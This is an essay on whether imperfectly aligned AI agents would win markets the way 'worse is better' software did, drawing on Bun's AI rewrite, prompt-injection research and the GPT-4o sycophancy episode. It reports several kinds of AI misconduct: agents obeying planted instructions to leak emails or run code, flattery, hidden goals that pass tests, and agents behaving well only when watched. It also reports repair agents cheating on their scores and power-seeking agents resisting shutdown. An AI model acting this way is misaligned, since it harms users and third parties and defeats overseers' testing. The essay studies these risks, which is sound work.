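Sumner created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. He wrote the first version alone in a year, in Zig, a language in which the programmer manages memory, as in C. Bun grew to more than 22 million downloads a month, but it leaked memory and sometimes crashed. In May 2026 he had an AI model translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner, 2026). The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the model's list price. He thinks that three engineers would have needed a year, during which they could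 have fixed nothing else, and that the company would never have agreed to it.

At $200,000 per engineer, the manual rewrite would have cost $600,000, so the price fell by a factor of less than four. The time fell by a factor of more than thirty, which probably mattered more, since few companies can leave a popular product untouched for a year.

He spent about three hours working out rules for translating Zig patterns into Rust, and tried them on three files before starting on the other 1,445. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. Whenever one copy wrote code, two others looked for mistakes in it, seeing only the code and not the reasoning behind it. Bun's tests were written in neither Zig nor Rust, so the team could run the same tests, with more than a million separate checks, on both versions.

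The new version fixed 128 bugs. In one test, memory use after 2,000 repetitions of the same job fell from 6,745 megabytes in the old Bun to 609 in the new one. The port also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, which is a check that something is true. Rust omits one kind of assertion from release builds, and in one place this removed a step the program needed.

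Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used, so he has an interest in the story. Some of his account can be checked. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which suggests that the new Bun was already running on many computers.

Rust may not be the only reason for the 128 fixes. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, a reply from the Zig side, Kelley (2026) recalls that Sumner moved fast, took on problems he wasn't ready for and got mediocre engineering results. Kelley thought this was a healthy way to learn, however. Sumner says that other Zig users don't have the bugs Bun had, and he blames the difficulty of combining Zig with JavaScript, which manages memory automatically.

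The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded more broadly, in a post that Willison (2026) reposted, that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't. That seems right for a program with tests as thorough as Bun's. Many old C programs have nothing like them, and without tests it is hard to tell whether a translation has preserved the behaviour that users rely on. Even Bun still uses C and C++ libraries, including the engine that runs the JavaScript, and about 4 per cent of its Rust code is marked unsafe, mostly in single lines that deal with those libraries.

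AI can also look for faults in C code that nobody intends to rewrite. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep agent found a memory error in SQLite, a C database program that Bun includes, before the faulty code reached an official release. Since the port, Bun's team has combined AI with fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to see what breaks it. After 100 billion runs, this had led to about 15 proposed repairs, written by the model and reviewed by people.

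Such searches help, but they don't make C safe. At Google's historical rate, another million lines of C or C++ would add roughly a thousand vulnerabilities. Attackers can run the same searches, and a fix doesn't protect a device until it is installed.

### Who pays in the meantime

A student project, Stanford's *Externalities in worse-is-better*, sets out the cost of waiting in a short formula. Suppose that a simpler design saves its builder ΔD hours once but costs ΔU extra hours each time anybody uses it. After n uses, the extra cost to everyone together is

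```
n × ΔU − ΔD
```

A large enough n will outweigh whatever the builder saved. The project admits that this compares the simple product with an ideal one that might have come later and reached fewer people. A fair calculation has to include the value users get from an early release.

Suppose a company can release a program now with a certain flaw, or in six months without it. Removing the flaw takes 2,000 hours of work, whether the company does it before or after release. The program will have 100,000 users from the first day and save each of them ten minutes a month, but the flaw wastes one minute of each user's time a month. It also lets attackers take over 1,000 users' computers a year, and each takeover causes ten hours of trouble for strangers. The table shows the effect of releasing now rather than waiting, in hours over five years.

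| | Company never repairs the flaw | Company repairs it after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Company's saving | +2,000 | 0 |
| Users' gain from having the program sooner | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Users' loss from the flaw | −100,000 | −20,000 |
| Strangers' loss | −50,000 | −10,000 |
| Total | −48,000 | +70,000 |

So releasing early does more good than harm overall only if the company later makes the repair. At the end of the first year, it could save other people 120,000 hours by spending 2,000 of its own. It may still have little reason to, because the strangers were never customers, and each user would gain only 48 minutes over the remaining four years and wouldn't spend three hours moving to another program to get them.

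Only the strangers' loss is an externality in the economist's sense, although the Stanford project also uses the word for the users' loss. Users who know about the flaw can weigh it against what the program does for them. The project's example of SQL, a language for querying databases, is closer to the strict meaning. SQL's designers in the 1970s expected people to type commands by hand. When websites began to build commands automatically and include whatever a visitor had typed, malicious visitors could insert their own commands. If a thief copies a shop's records this way, the victims include customers who had no say in how the shop built its website.

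If AI cut the repair from 2,000 hours to 100, a little bad publicity might be enough to make it worthwhile for the company. AI would help most with flaws like this one, which do a lot of harm in total but too little to any one customer to make them leave.

### Flaws that other people build on

Compatibility, as well as cost, can prevent repairs. Sumner could replace all of Bun's Zig code because Bun's users write JavaScript and never see the Zig, but he could not have repaired JavaScript itself. Brendan Eich designed JavaScript in ten days in 1995 to meet a deadline for the Netscape browser, and its rules for deciding whether two values are equal are notoriously odd. Bun has to follow those rules in Rust just as it did in Zig, because the programs it runs depend on them. Similarly, if someone rewrote all of Linux in Rust, C programmers would still need the retry loop.

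METAR, a code for weather reports from 1968, has lasted for the same reason. Its designers made messages as short as possible because communication lines were slow. Lines are now fast, but so many people and systems use the code that American pilots still have to learn its abbreviations.

How much harm a flaw causes therefore seems a poor guide to whether anyone will repair it. Bun's leaks were a nuisance and were gone in a fortnight, while C's missing lengths have caused security failures for decades and are still there. A maker can repair a flaw inside its own product once it finds the repair worth the money. When other people's programs depend on the flawed behaviour, the maker usually has to keep it available alongside the better version, as Berkeley did with its switch. Python's developers replaced the old behaviour outright, but they doubted that any program relied on it. People who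 move to the new version get most of what Gabriel predicted, though often decades later than he expected. Everyone else still has to live with the flaw, including people whose only connection with it is through somebody else's computer.

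## What counts as worse in an AI agent

The defects in Gabriel's examples were ordinary ones, such as a missing function or a system call that gave up when somebody pressed a key. Anyone who applies his thesis to AI agents has to claim in addition that misalignment is the same sort of defect. The full argument has four premises:

1. Simple, early, partly correct software displaced more rigorous rivals.
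2. The alignment faults of AI agents are of a kind that markets tolerated in software.
3. Buyers would take the earlier agent despite these faults.
4. Developers would release it.

Imperfectly aligned agents would therefore displace rivals that come out later or can do less because their makers spent more on alignment.

Premises 3 and 4 would almost be enough by themselves, because if developers release these agents and buyers choose them, careful developers lose sales regardless of what happened to Unix. But the market for agents is too young to have much of a track record, so the history of software is meant to give a reason to expect that people buying agents will behave like earlier software buyers. That history only partly supports Gabriel's thesis. Unix did overtake more rigorous systems, but its price, hardware and licence all helped. In the software markets that economists studied,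 a better product usually overtook a popular one once reviewers could see the difference.

Simplicity has no obvious counterpart here either, since no capable agent is simple to build. The nearest equivalent is skipping some alignment work. Researchers call the extra cost, delay or lost performance from this work the alignment tax. A developer who skips the work can release sooner, much as Unix's builders released their system without the 60 pages of code that ITS needed.

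### Who has argued something like this

The essay *AI is Worse Is Better* applies Gabriel's thesis to language models, especially those that write software. It cites a Wired survey of 730 software engineers, nearly 75 per cent of whom used such models at least once a week. Critics complain that the resulting code is bloated, repetitive, insecure and hard to maintain. The essay argues that it hardly matters whether they are right, because the models provide about half of the right thing through a very simple interface for twenty dollars a month, so they will spread now and improve later. The essay extends this argument to law, medicine and most other fields. In medicine, for example, a chatbot's advice is worse than a doctor's, but it is available to many people who can't get a doctor's.

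This is an unacknowledged change to Gabriel's thesis. He gave priority to a simple implementation, but a language model is simple only to use. The essay also covers only unreliable work, not agents that pursue something their users never wanted.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came much closer to the conclusion with a different argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he asks why anyone would deploy a capable agent that would, in some circumstances, seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. He begins with the reasons not to deploy one. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects that companies will struggle to sell them, not that large numbers of robots will kill people's cats. Unsafe products can also lose their makers a lot of money. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated 20 billion dollars directly,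 and more in cancelled orders.

Carlsmith worries about agents that do well in testing but may misbehave elsewhere. He thinks these will be substantially easier to build than agents that behave well everywhere. He doesn't expect anyone to deploy an agent whose misbehavior makes it obviously useless. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees cleverer than any human, which will design vaccines and business strategies in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about people and would take power if they had a good opportunity, but in a pandemic somebody would use them anyway.

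In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems are subject to natural selection. Selection operates wherever things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how widely they spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, copy what works into the next ones and abandon the rest. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, adds that selection often favours "selfish" traits, which expand AIs' influence at people's expense. The word doesn't imply a motive, so an AI that helps people build a more intelligent successor they understand less well has behaved selfishly, because people end up with less control.

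Gabriel also used an evolutionary argument in 1992, and his "survival characteristics" are close to what Hendrycks means by fitness. But an evolutionary argument needs an account of who does the selecting. Selection would favour good behaviour if buyers reliably dropped every agent that misbehaved, but they would have to notice the misbehaviour and have a reason to care.

Nobody seems to have published an argument that connects Gabriel's thesis to misalignment. *AI is Worse Is Better* discusses the thesis but not misalignment, and Carlsmith and Hendrycks reach their conclusions about misalignment without using the thesis. Premise 2, that markets have tolerated faults of this kind before, therefore has no published defence to examine and can be tested only by looking at the faults themselves.

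### Five faults

The table compares five different ways an agent can be worse than its rival, using the conditions that decided how long flaws in software lasted. The last column applies Gabriel's requirement that the first version be "basically right", so that later additions can complete it.

| Fault | Does the buyer see it? | Who bears the cost? | Can the developer repair it after release? | Basically right? |
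|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missing skill | At once | The buyer | Yes, by adding it | Yes |
| An unreliable skill | After some use | Mostly the buyer | Usually, by degrees | Yes, if mistakes are easy to catch |
| Flattery of the user | Seldom | Mostly the buyer | In part | Not for giving advice |
| Obedience to instructions planted by outsiders | Usually only after an attack | The buyer, and others whose data or accounts the agent can reach | In part | Only for work on trusted material |
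| An unintended goal that tests do not reveal | No | Possibly anyone | Only after somebody discovers it | No |

A missing skill in an AI agent is easy to notice, like missing footnotes in a word processor. An accountant whose agent can't read spreadsheets will find out on the first morning and buy a different one.

Unreliability takes longer to judge, partly because agents work in many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, any wrong step spoils the task, and mistakes are independent. It will finish a 50-step task correctly about 60 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, that rises to about 95 per cent. A buyer who checks the results will notice the difference within a week or two and will pay for it. Markets have always tolerated both of these faults in software, but neither is a fault of alignment, because the agent is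 trying to do the right task.

Flattery is different because the buyer may like it. Suppose a shop owner asks an agent whether to open a second branch, and the agent praises the plan although the accounts show falling sales. The owner sees a helpful answer and has no honest one to compare it with. Carlsmith describes how training can produce this fault. Developers often train a model to give answers that people rate highly, but ratings are a good guide to quality only when the raters can tell whether an answer is good. When they can't, training rewards whatever pleases them. Unlike Gabriel's users, who knew roughly what they were giving up when they chose Unix, the shop owner is unaware of giving anything up.

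Vulnerability to prompt injection is the agent fault that most resembles a traditional software flaw. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads it for its user carries the command out. Fortune (2025) gives examples of text, possibly invisible to a person, that makes an agent share its user's emails or drain a bank account. In a survey by the security company Menlo, reported in TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, 36 per cent of consumers had given agents access to their email and 20 per cent to financial accounts.

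This fault is the best case for premise 2. Like a buffer overflow in C, it does the buyer no harm until an attacker finds it, and some of the victims are people other than the buyer. People kept buying software with buffer overflows for decades. Whether an agent with this fault is basically right depends on its job, as it did for C. The agent may be adequate for sorting a company's own invoices but unfit to answer letters from strangers.

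An unintended goal is harder to find because it can produce the right behaviour during testing. In one of Carlsmith's examples, developers train a system to find the exit of a maze, and in every training maze a green arrow marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, but nobody can tell until it enters a maze where the arrow is somewhere else and goes to the arrow. The agent that marked a shop's complaints as resolved without answering them could have passed its tests in the same way. If every complaint in the tests was easy to answer, an agent trying to empty the list would have answered them all, just as an agent trying to satisfy customers would.

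Even a large test can miss such a case. Suppose the two goals lead to different actions in one task out of 100,000. A developer who tries the agent on 10,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will do the wrong thing about ten times a day. This assumes the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Carlsmith adds that a sufficiently capable agent with long-term aims would have a reason to behave well while developers were watching, since good behaviour is what gets it deployed. In that case, more testing of the same kind would reveal very little.

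An agent with the wrong goal fails Gabriel's condition outright, because giving it more skills makes it better at pursuing the wrong thing. Software offers few parallels. The closest in the history of Unix and its rivals is probably the back door in Multics that reached the Pentagon. But Karger and Schell put it there on purpose, and the Pentagon couldn't have tolerated it because it didn't know about it.

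Premise 2 is therefore true of faults that aren't misalignment, fairly persuasive for planted instructions, doubtful for flattery and unsupported for hidden goals. Buyers also push developers to fix misalignment they can see. Carlsmith suggests that something like misalignment made GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, less useful than it might have been. It seemed to know a lot of basic medicine, but its developers had trained it to continue a piece of text, not to help anyone, so the knowledge was hard to get out. A company that fixed this would have gained customers. Such market pressure removes misalignment that annoys people, but any they don't notice remains.

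### Replacing a model

Agents are much easier to repair than Unix in one respect. Most people use an agent over the internet, and its model runs on the developer's computers. When the developer replaces the model, every customer gets the new version at the next request, without installing anything. Berkeley repaired the interrupted system call in 1983, but some programmers still hadn't benefited thirty years later.

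OpenAI relies on this for Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. It uses automated attackers to look for new forms of prompt injection, then releases defences as quickly as it can. In the case TechRadar describes, researchers at Salt Labs found that an email could make the agent Manus run code the user hadn't asked for. Manus warned its owner about the email only after running the code. The hole has since been closed.

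Developers who publish their models give up this power. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like. The developer can publish a better version but can't recall the old one, or stop people from retraining their copies in ways that undo its work on alignment. As with C and Unix, old versions survive wherever nobody bothers to replace them.

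Models with published weights, which can't be withdrawn once released, also seem to be among the easier ones to hijack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found "remarkably low resistance" to planted instructions in several leading models of this kind, although the same models did well on ordinary tests of ability. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, which sells access to a competing model, Gemini, but they reported successful attacks on Gemini too.

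Replacing the model doesn't always fix the agent. Many agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and an attacker who gets a false fact or an instruction into those notes can affect what the agent does weeks later. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes a security specialist who says that researchers, rather than criminals, have done most of the memory poisoning so far. If these attacks become common, developers will have to clean up the old model's notes as well as install a new model.

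### Planted instructions in 2026

In an SQL injection attack, a website visitor inserts their own commands into the site's database query. Programmers stopped this by sending the site's command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that language models have no such separation. A model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix this flaw as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

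C has a similar weakness. A C compiler can't check a length that the program never recorded, just as a model can't check a boundary between orders and information that its input doesn't contain. Developers can train the model to guess where the boundary lies, and it will usually guess correctly, but attackers look for the cases where it doesn't. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks swindlers use on people, which are harder to filter out than a suspicious string. Fortune reported that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

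Models have improved a good deal since then. By the autumn of 2026, according to Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models and some versions of Anthropic's Claude resisted more than 99 per cent of the attacks reused from a public hacking competition. More capable automated attackers could still succeed against even the most robust models in the study.

The evidence for particular repairs is mixed. One repair is to train the model on examples of attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a larger collection may mostly repeat the same attack. *RAISED* (2026) presents a training method for resisting attacks written without studying the defended model. It also tests an automated attacker that adapts to the model, but against most of the defences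 this attacker never had a success to learn from. The paper does not count this in the defences' favour, and calls resistance to adaptive attackers "an open question".

Another approach is to leave the model as it is and limit what the agent may do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tests one such defence, Progent. Without it, attacks on an agent using the workplace chat program Slack succeeded 58 per cent of the time. With it, the average success rate across Slack, banking and office tasks was 4.2 per cent, and an attack designed to get round Progent did no better, at 2.6 per cent. That is encouraging compared with the record of defences inside the model, where attacks almost never succeeded until attackers adapted to the defences, and then succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. But the test used only one handmade attack and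 three runs, and the paper calls the contrast "suggestive, not conclusive".

Limits of this sort can make an agent less useful to the buyer. The Record mentions a proposed defence whose author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". An agent that can't send email can't email the user's passwords to a thief, but it also can't reply to the user's messages. Here the alignment tax is a visible loss of function, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never happen.

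### Repair by other AI systems

Some alignment faults may take little effort to reduce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten of them, including flattery, prompt injection, deception and exploiting badly specified goals. Two of the three researchers were at Anthropic.

For each fault, five agents read the research and proposed training methods for a small model. Each attempt had about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests, and the agents shared their scores and tried again for up to 48 hours. The researchers kept one more test hidden to check whether improvements carried over to it. They threw out any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

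They measured progress on each test by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

```
share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)
```

If a model sticks to the truth in 60 per cent of conversations with a mistaken user, and in 70 per cent after training, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100 per cent. To combine the tests, the researchers took the geometric mean of these shares, which multiplies them and takes the corresponding root. Shares of 0.5 and 0 on two tests have an ordinary average of 0.25 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't get a good total by solving one easy test and ignoring the rest.

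The best-scoring methods improved scores on the hidden test for all ten faults. The methods chosen for further trials also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the original size. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150.

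These reductions were partial. In two comparisons on flattery, the complete system closed 23.3 and 29.4 per cent of the gap, so most of the fault remained.

Another trial also bears on premise 4. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten faults. Anthropic's released version, which had full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The best method used only about 2,400 examples. If most of the measurable improvement takes two or three days, a careful developer needn't be late, and the argument is much weaker for these faults. However, the agents had practised on the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the trial covered only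 the ten faults.

The method also depends on having a test. Chen and colleagues note that a new or rare fault may have none, which leaves the agents nothing to measure improvement against. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each attempted repair would take days to score. The agents making the repairs also need monitoring. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. The researchers caught and excluded these, but they note that their agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

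A good score can even conceal a fault. Carlsmith gives the example of a developer who penalises a system for lying. The system may learn to avoid only the lies that the developer would detect, and it would then look the same on the developer's test as a system that had learnt not to lie. Carlsmith calls such repairs "band-aids". The hidden tests used by Chen and colleagues give some protection, since a model that had merely learnt the public tests would probably do badly on them, but they wouldn't expose a model that could recognise tests in general.

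### Harm before the repair

Gabriel's advice to release half of the right thing and improve it later is good when leaving out the other half does little damage. A Unix program that failed on an interrupted system call might lose an afternoon's work, but its user could run it again, and the programmer could add a loop to retry the call. Repairing an agent that sends money to the wrong account prevents further errors but doesn't recover the money already sent.

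Quick replacement helps less than it might seem to, because a developer has to discover a fault before repairing it. If an agent does h harmful things a day, nobody notices for D days, and the repair then takes R days, the number of harmful acts is

```
h × (D + R)
```

If the agent that goes wrong ten times a day runs for 90 days before anyone notices, and the repair takes another 30, it does 1,200 harmful things. Cutting the repair to one day reduces the total to 910. Noticing the fault after five days reduces it to 350, even if the repair still takes 30. Hosting the model centrally shortens the repair time, R, but it shortens the detection time, D, only if the developer also watches what the agent does. D is likely to be longest for faults that tests don't reveal.

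Unix and C did lasting harm too. Fixing the software that the Morris worm exploited could not undo the worm's damage, so agents differ from earlier software partly in degree. But a buffer overflow usually needs an attacker to cause such harm, while an agent with the wrong goal acts on it unprompted. Every customer's agent may also run on the same model, so all of them can fail in the same way at the same time.

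The severity of an agent's worst failure matters as well as how often it fails. Carlsmith compares a failed bridge, which does limited damage and then stops, with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. He thinks a highly capable agent seeking power would be more like the virus, since it might copy itself and resist attempts to stop it. Aircraft became safe through trial and error, including many crashes, but a developer can't count on a second release if a single error could be as serious as an escaped virus.

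Carlsmith doesn't think disaster is certain. Early failures in weaker systems could lead to recalls, new laws and better practice, just as nuclear accidents led several countries to build fewer reactors. He expects many such failures to be containable, but he also expects these warnings to become rarer as agents improve, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem, because a more capable agent can better predict which misbehaviour people will catch. Gabriel relied on a large population of dissatisfied users to get the missing half built, but users of such an agent would notice fewer and fewer faults to complain about.

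## Whether buyers would choose the less carefully aligned agent

Some alignment work makes a product more useful to the person paying for it, which gives buyers a good reason to prefer the better aligned version. In an early example from 2022, OpenAI set out to make GPT-3 follow instructions rather than just continue a text. It paid people to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then trained new versions, called InstructGPT, to give answers like those ranked highly. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that raters preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, with 175 billion.

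A developer who skipped this work to save time would have had a worse product to sell. That is the best case against premise 3, which holds that buyers would take the earlier agent despite its alignment faults. But the raters were paid to compare answers, and they could see whether the model had done what it was told. We can learn little from their preference about faults that buyers can't see or that they enjoy.

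### Restricting agents instead of refusing them

Companies seem to adopt agents and then restrict what they can do. If they strongly objected to agents they couldn't trust, many would refuse to use any, but there is little good evidence of outright refusal in 2025 or 2026. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025 in which 62 per cent of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

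The most detailed evidence comes from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on systems already in use or on trial. Of the 60 such systems with data on this point, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance instead of letting the agent plan it.

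The restrictions depended on the job. One agent investigated faults in a company's systems but could only write reports for engineers, who made any changes themselves. Others could write code, but only in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where automatic checks ran before the code reached the real one. Several teams released their agents to their own staff first, because mistakes there did less harm and an expert was nearby. Pan and colleagues conclude that organisations deliberately gave up capability for control.

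Gabriel's users learnt to expect less from Unix and put up with it. These companies also put up with unreliable agents, but they changed the job so that unreliability mattered less. They seem to have worried less about security than about correctness. The teams interviewed mostly relied on restrictions such as read-only access for security, although 69 per cent of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

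Pan and colleagues recruited people who build agents, largely through their own contacts and through events about agents, so their sample probably leaves out companies that considered agents and rejected them. The database of surviving businesses used in the research on pioneers has the same weakness. Of the practitioners who had compared an agent with other solutions, 83 per cent preferred the agent, but these were people who went on to deploy one.

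### What a trustworthy agent is worth

Supervision reduces the buyer's need for alignment. An agent that can only write reports can't damage the systems it reports on, whatever goal it has. But supervision is expensive, so an agent that needs less of it should sell for more.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, and an employee who costs $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each one. The checks cost $2,000 a month. If the company trusted a better aligned agent enough to check only one task in ten, the checks would cost $200, and the company should be willing to pay up to $1,800 a month more for that agent.

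The company will pay that premium only if it knows which agent deserves the lighter checks. If it can't tell them apart, it will check both in full, and the careful developer will get no reward for the extra work, as in the market for lemons. The company's own checks will help it notice common faults. An agent that goes wrong once in 50 tasks will do so about 20 times in the first month, but one that goes wrong once in 100,000 tasks will, on average, take more than eight years to do so.

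Buyers therefore need information from the developer or from independent testers, but little of it is public. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 widely used agents on sale at the end of 2025, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The developers of 25 agents had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 agents the search found no information on testing by outsiders. Only four agents had safety reports covering the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

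The distinction matters because an agent may run a bad command that its model writes. Most of the 30 agents used models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a company selling an agent could cite the model developer's tests without testing its own product.

Some published information was also of little use to buyers. HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, said that an outside firm had tried to break into its system, but gave neither the method nor the results. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, needed as little human involvement as any agent in the Index, yet Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of it. Nine developers published scores for their agents' abilities, but often none for safety. A buyer can compare such agents on ability and price but has to guess how safe they are.

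Developers may have done the tests without publishing the results. Staufer and colleagues used public documents and did not test the agents themselves, and only four developers sent substantive comments when asked for corrections. A large customer can also demand confidential test results before signing a contract, but small businesses and individuals usually can't.

A careful rival that arrives late has one advantage over the late rivals of Unix, because customers can often replace the model an agent depends on. Fourteen of the 20 teams in the study of deployed agents used a standard model and controlled it through written instructions, without training it further, and nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between model suppliers. Switching still takes work, because teams adjust their instructions and tests to the behavior of one model. Pan and colleagues found that some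 teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke their workflows. The careful rival therefore seems to have limited time to catch up, as in Arthur's model, but probably more than it would have against an early operating system.

### A flattering update

All of this assumes that buyers would reject misalignment if they could see it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, that made it praise almost anything users suggested, a fault many of them apparently liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* dates the release to 25 April. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes the model as supporting even delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI announced on 29 April that it had withdrawn the update.

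Users' approval was part of the cause. During training, a reward signal scores the model's answers, and the model is pushed towards answers with high scores. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before releasing the update to everyone, OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users who had the old one. The results seemed to show that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically measured flattery. Willison (2025) believes the company's biggest mistake was trusting the measurements over the testers.

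The same product therefore did well with a small group of users and, within days, badly with the public. The likely reason is that each person in the test saw only the praise for their own ideas. After the release, people could read the absurd ideas that ChatGPT had praised for others, and the praise they had received themselves must have looked less valuable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

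The withdrawal shows that public embarrassment can correct an extreme, visible alignment fault much faster than programmers corrected the interrupted system call. It gives less reason to think that milder flattery would be corrected. The update passed the tests that normally decide whether a change is an improvement, and people noticed the flattery because it was ridiculous. A version half as flattering might have done just as well in the A/B test and attracted no attention afterwards.

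Many users were also attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many protested that OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. More protests followed when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Many protesters said they missed the model's warmth or companionship, and OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version months before the first protests, so flattery was not the only appeal. But warmth and flattery are hard to separate in a product, and a developer that removes one may lose customers who wanted the other.

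### How people rate a flatterer

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran experiments to test the appeal of flattery. They first measured how often 11 leading models flattered users. One source was a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the writer was wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time on average.

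In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with an AI model for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues instructed one version of the model to treat the person's conduct as reasonable and justified, and another to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified. Each version was used in about half the conversations.

People who had talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9 per cent higher in quality, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher (about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale). They were also 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants often described flattering models as "objective" or "fair", so they weren't knowingly choosing comfort over honesty.

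Cheng and colleagues compared a model that sided with people to one that condemned them, and included no neutral model. Almost anyone might prefer the first. The experiment therefore can't show whether customers prefer flattery to balanced advice, which a company deciding how to train an agent would want to know. It also recorded people's stated intentions after one conversation. Someone who follows flattering advice and loses a friend may think differently about the product a year later.

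Even so, these results are consistent with the GPT-4o episode, and both limit the lesson of InstructGPT. Buyers reward alignment when they can easily judge an answer, but they may well reward misalignment when they ask for advice about their own conduct.

### Models trained to win customers

Flattery misleads the buyer. But a company may also buy an agent to deal with other people, and it could then profit from the agent's faults. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with models that wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

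El and Zou used two small models with published weights, one Qwen and one Llama. For the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches for it. A third model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies, each of whom gave their thoughts and chose a pitch. El and Zou trained the model that wrote the pitches on the one most customers preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the customers thought. The original instructions told the models to stay truthful.

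After training, each model competed with its untrained version on products it had not seen before. A win rate of 50 per cent would mean the two were equally matched. GPT-4o, a separate model, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second training method.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
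|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six rows, misleading messages became more common as the model became more persuasive. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where misleading posts rose from about 17 per thousand to 48. In one example, a post about a bombing raised the death toll from at least 78 to 80. In a sales example, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

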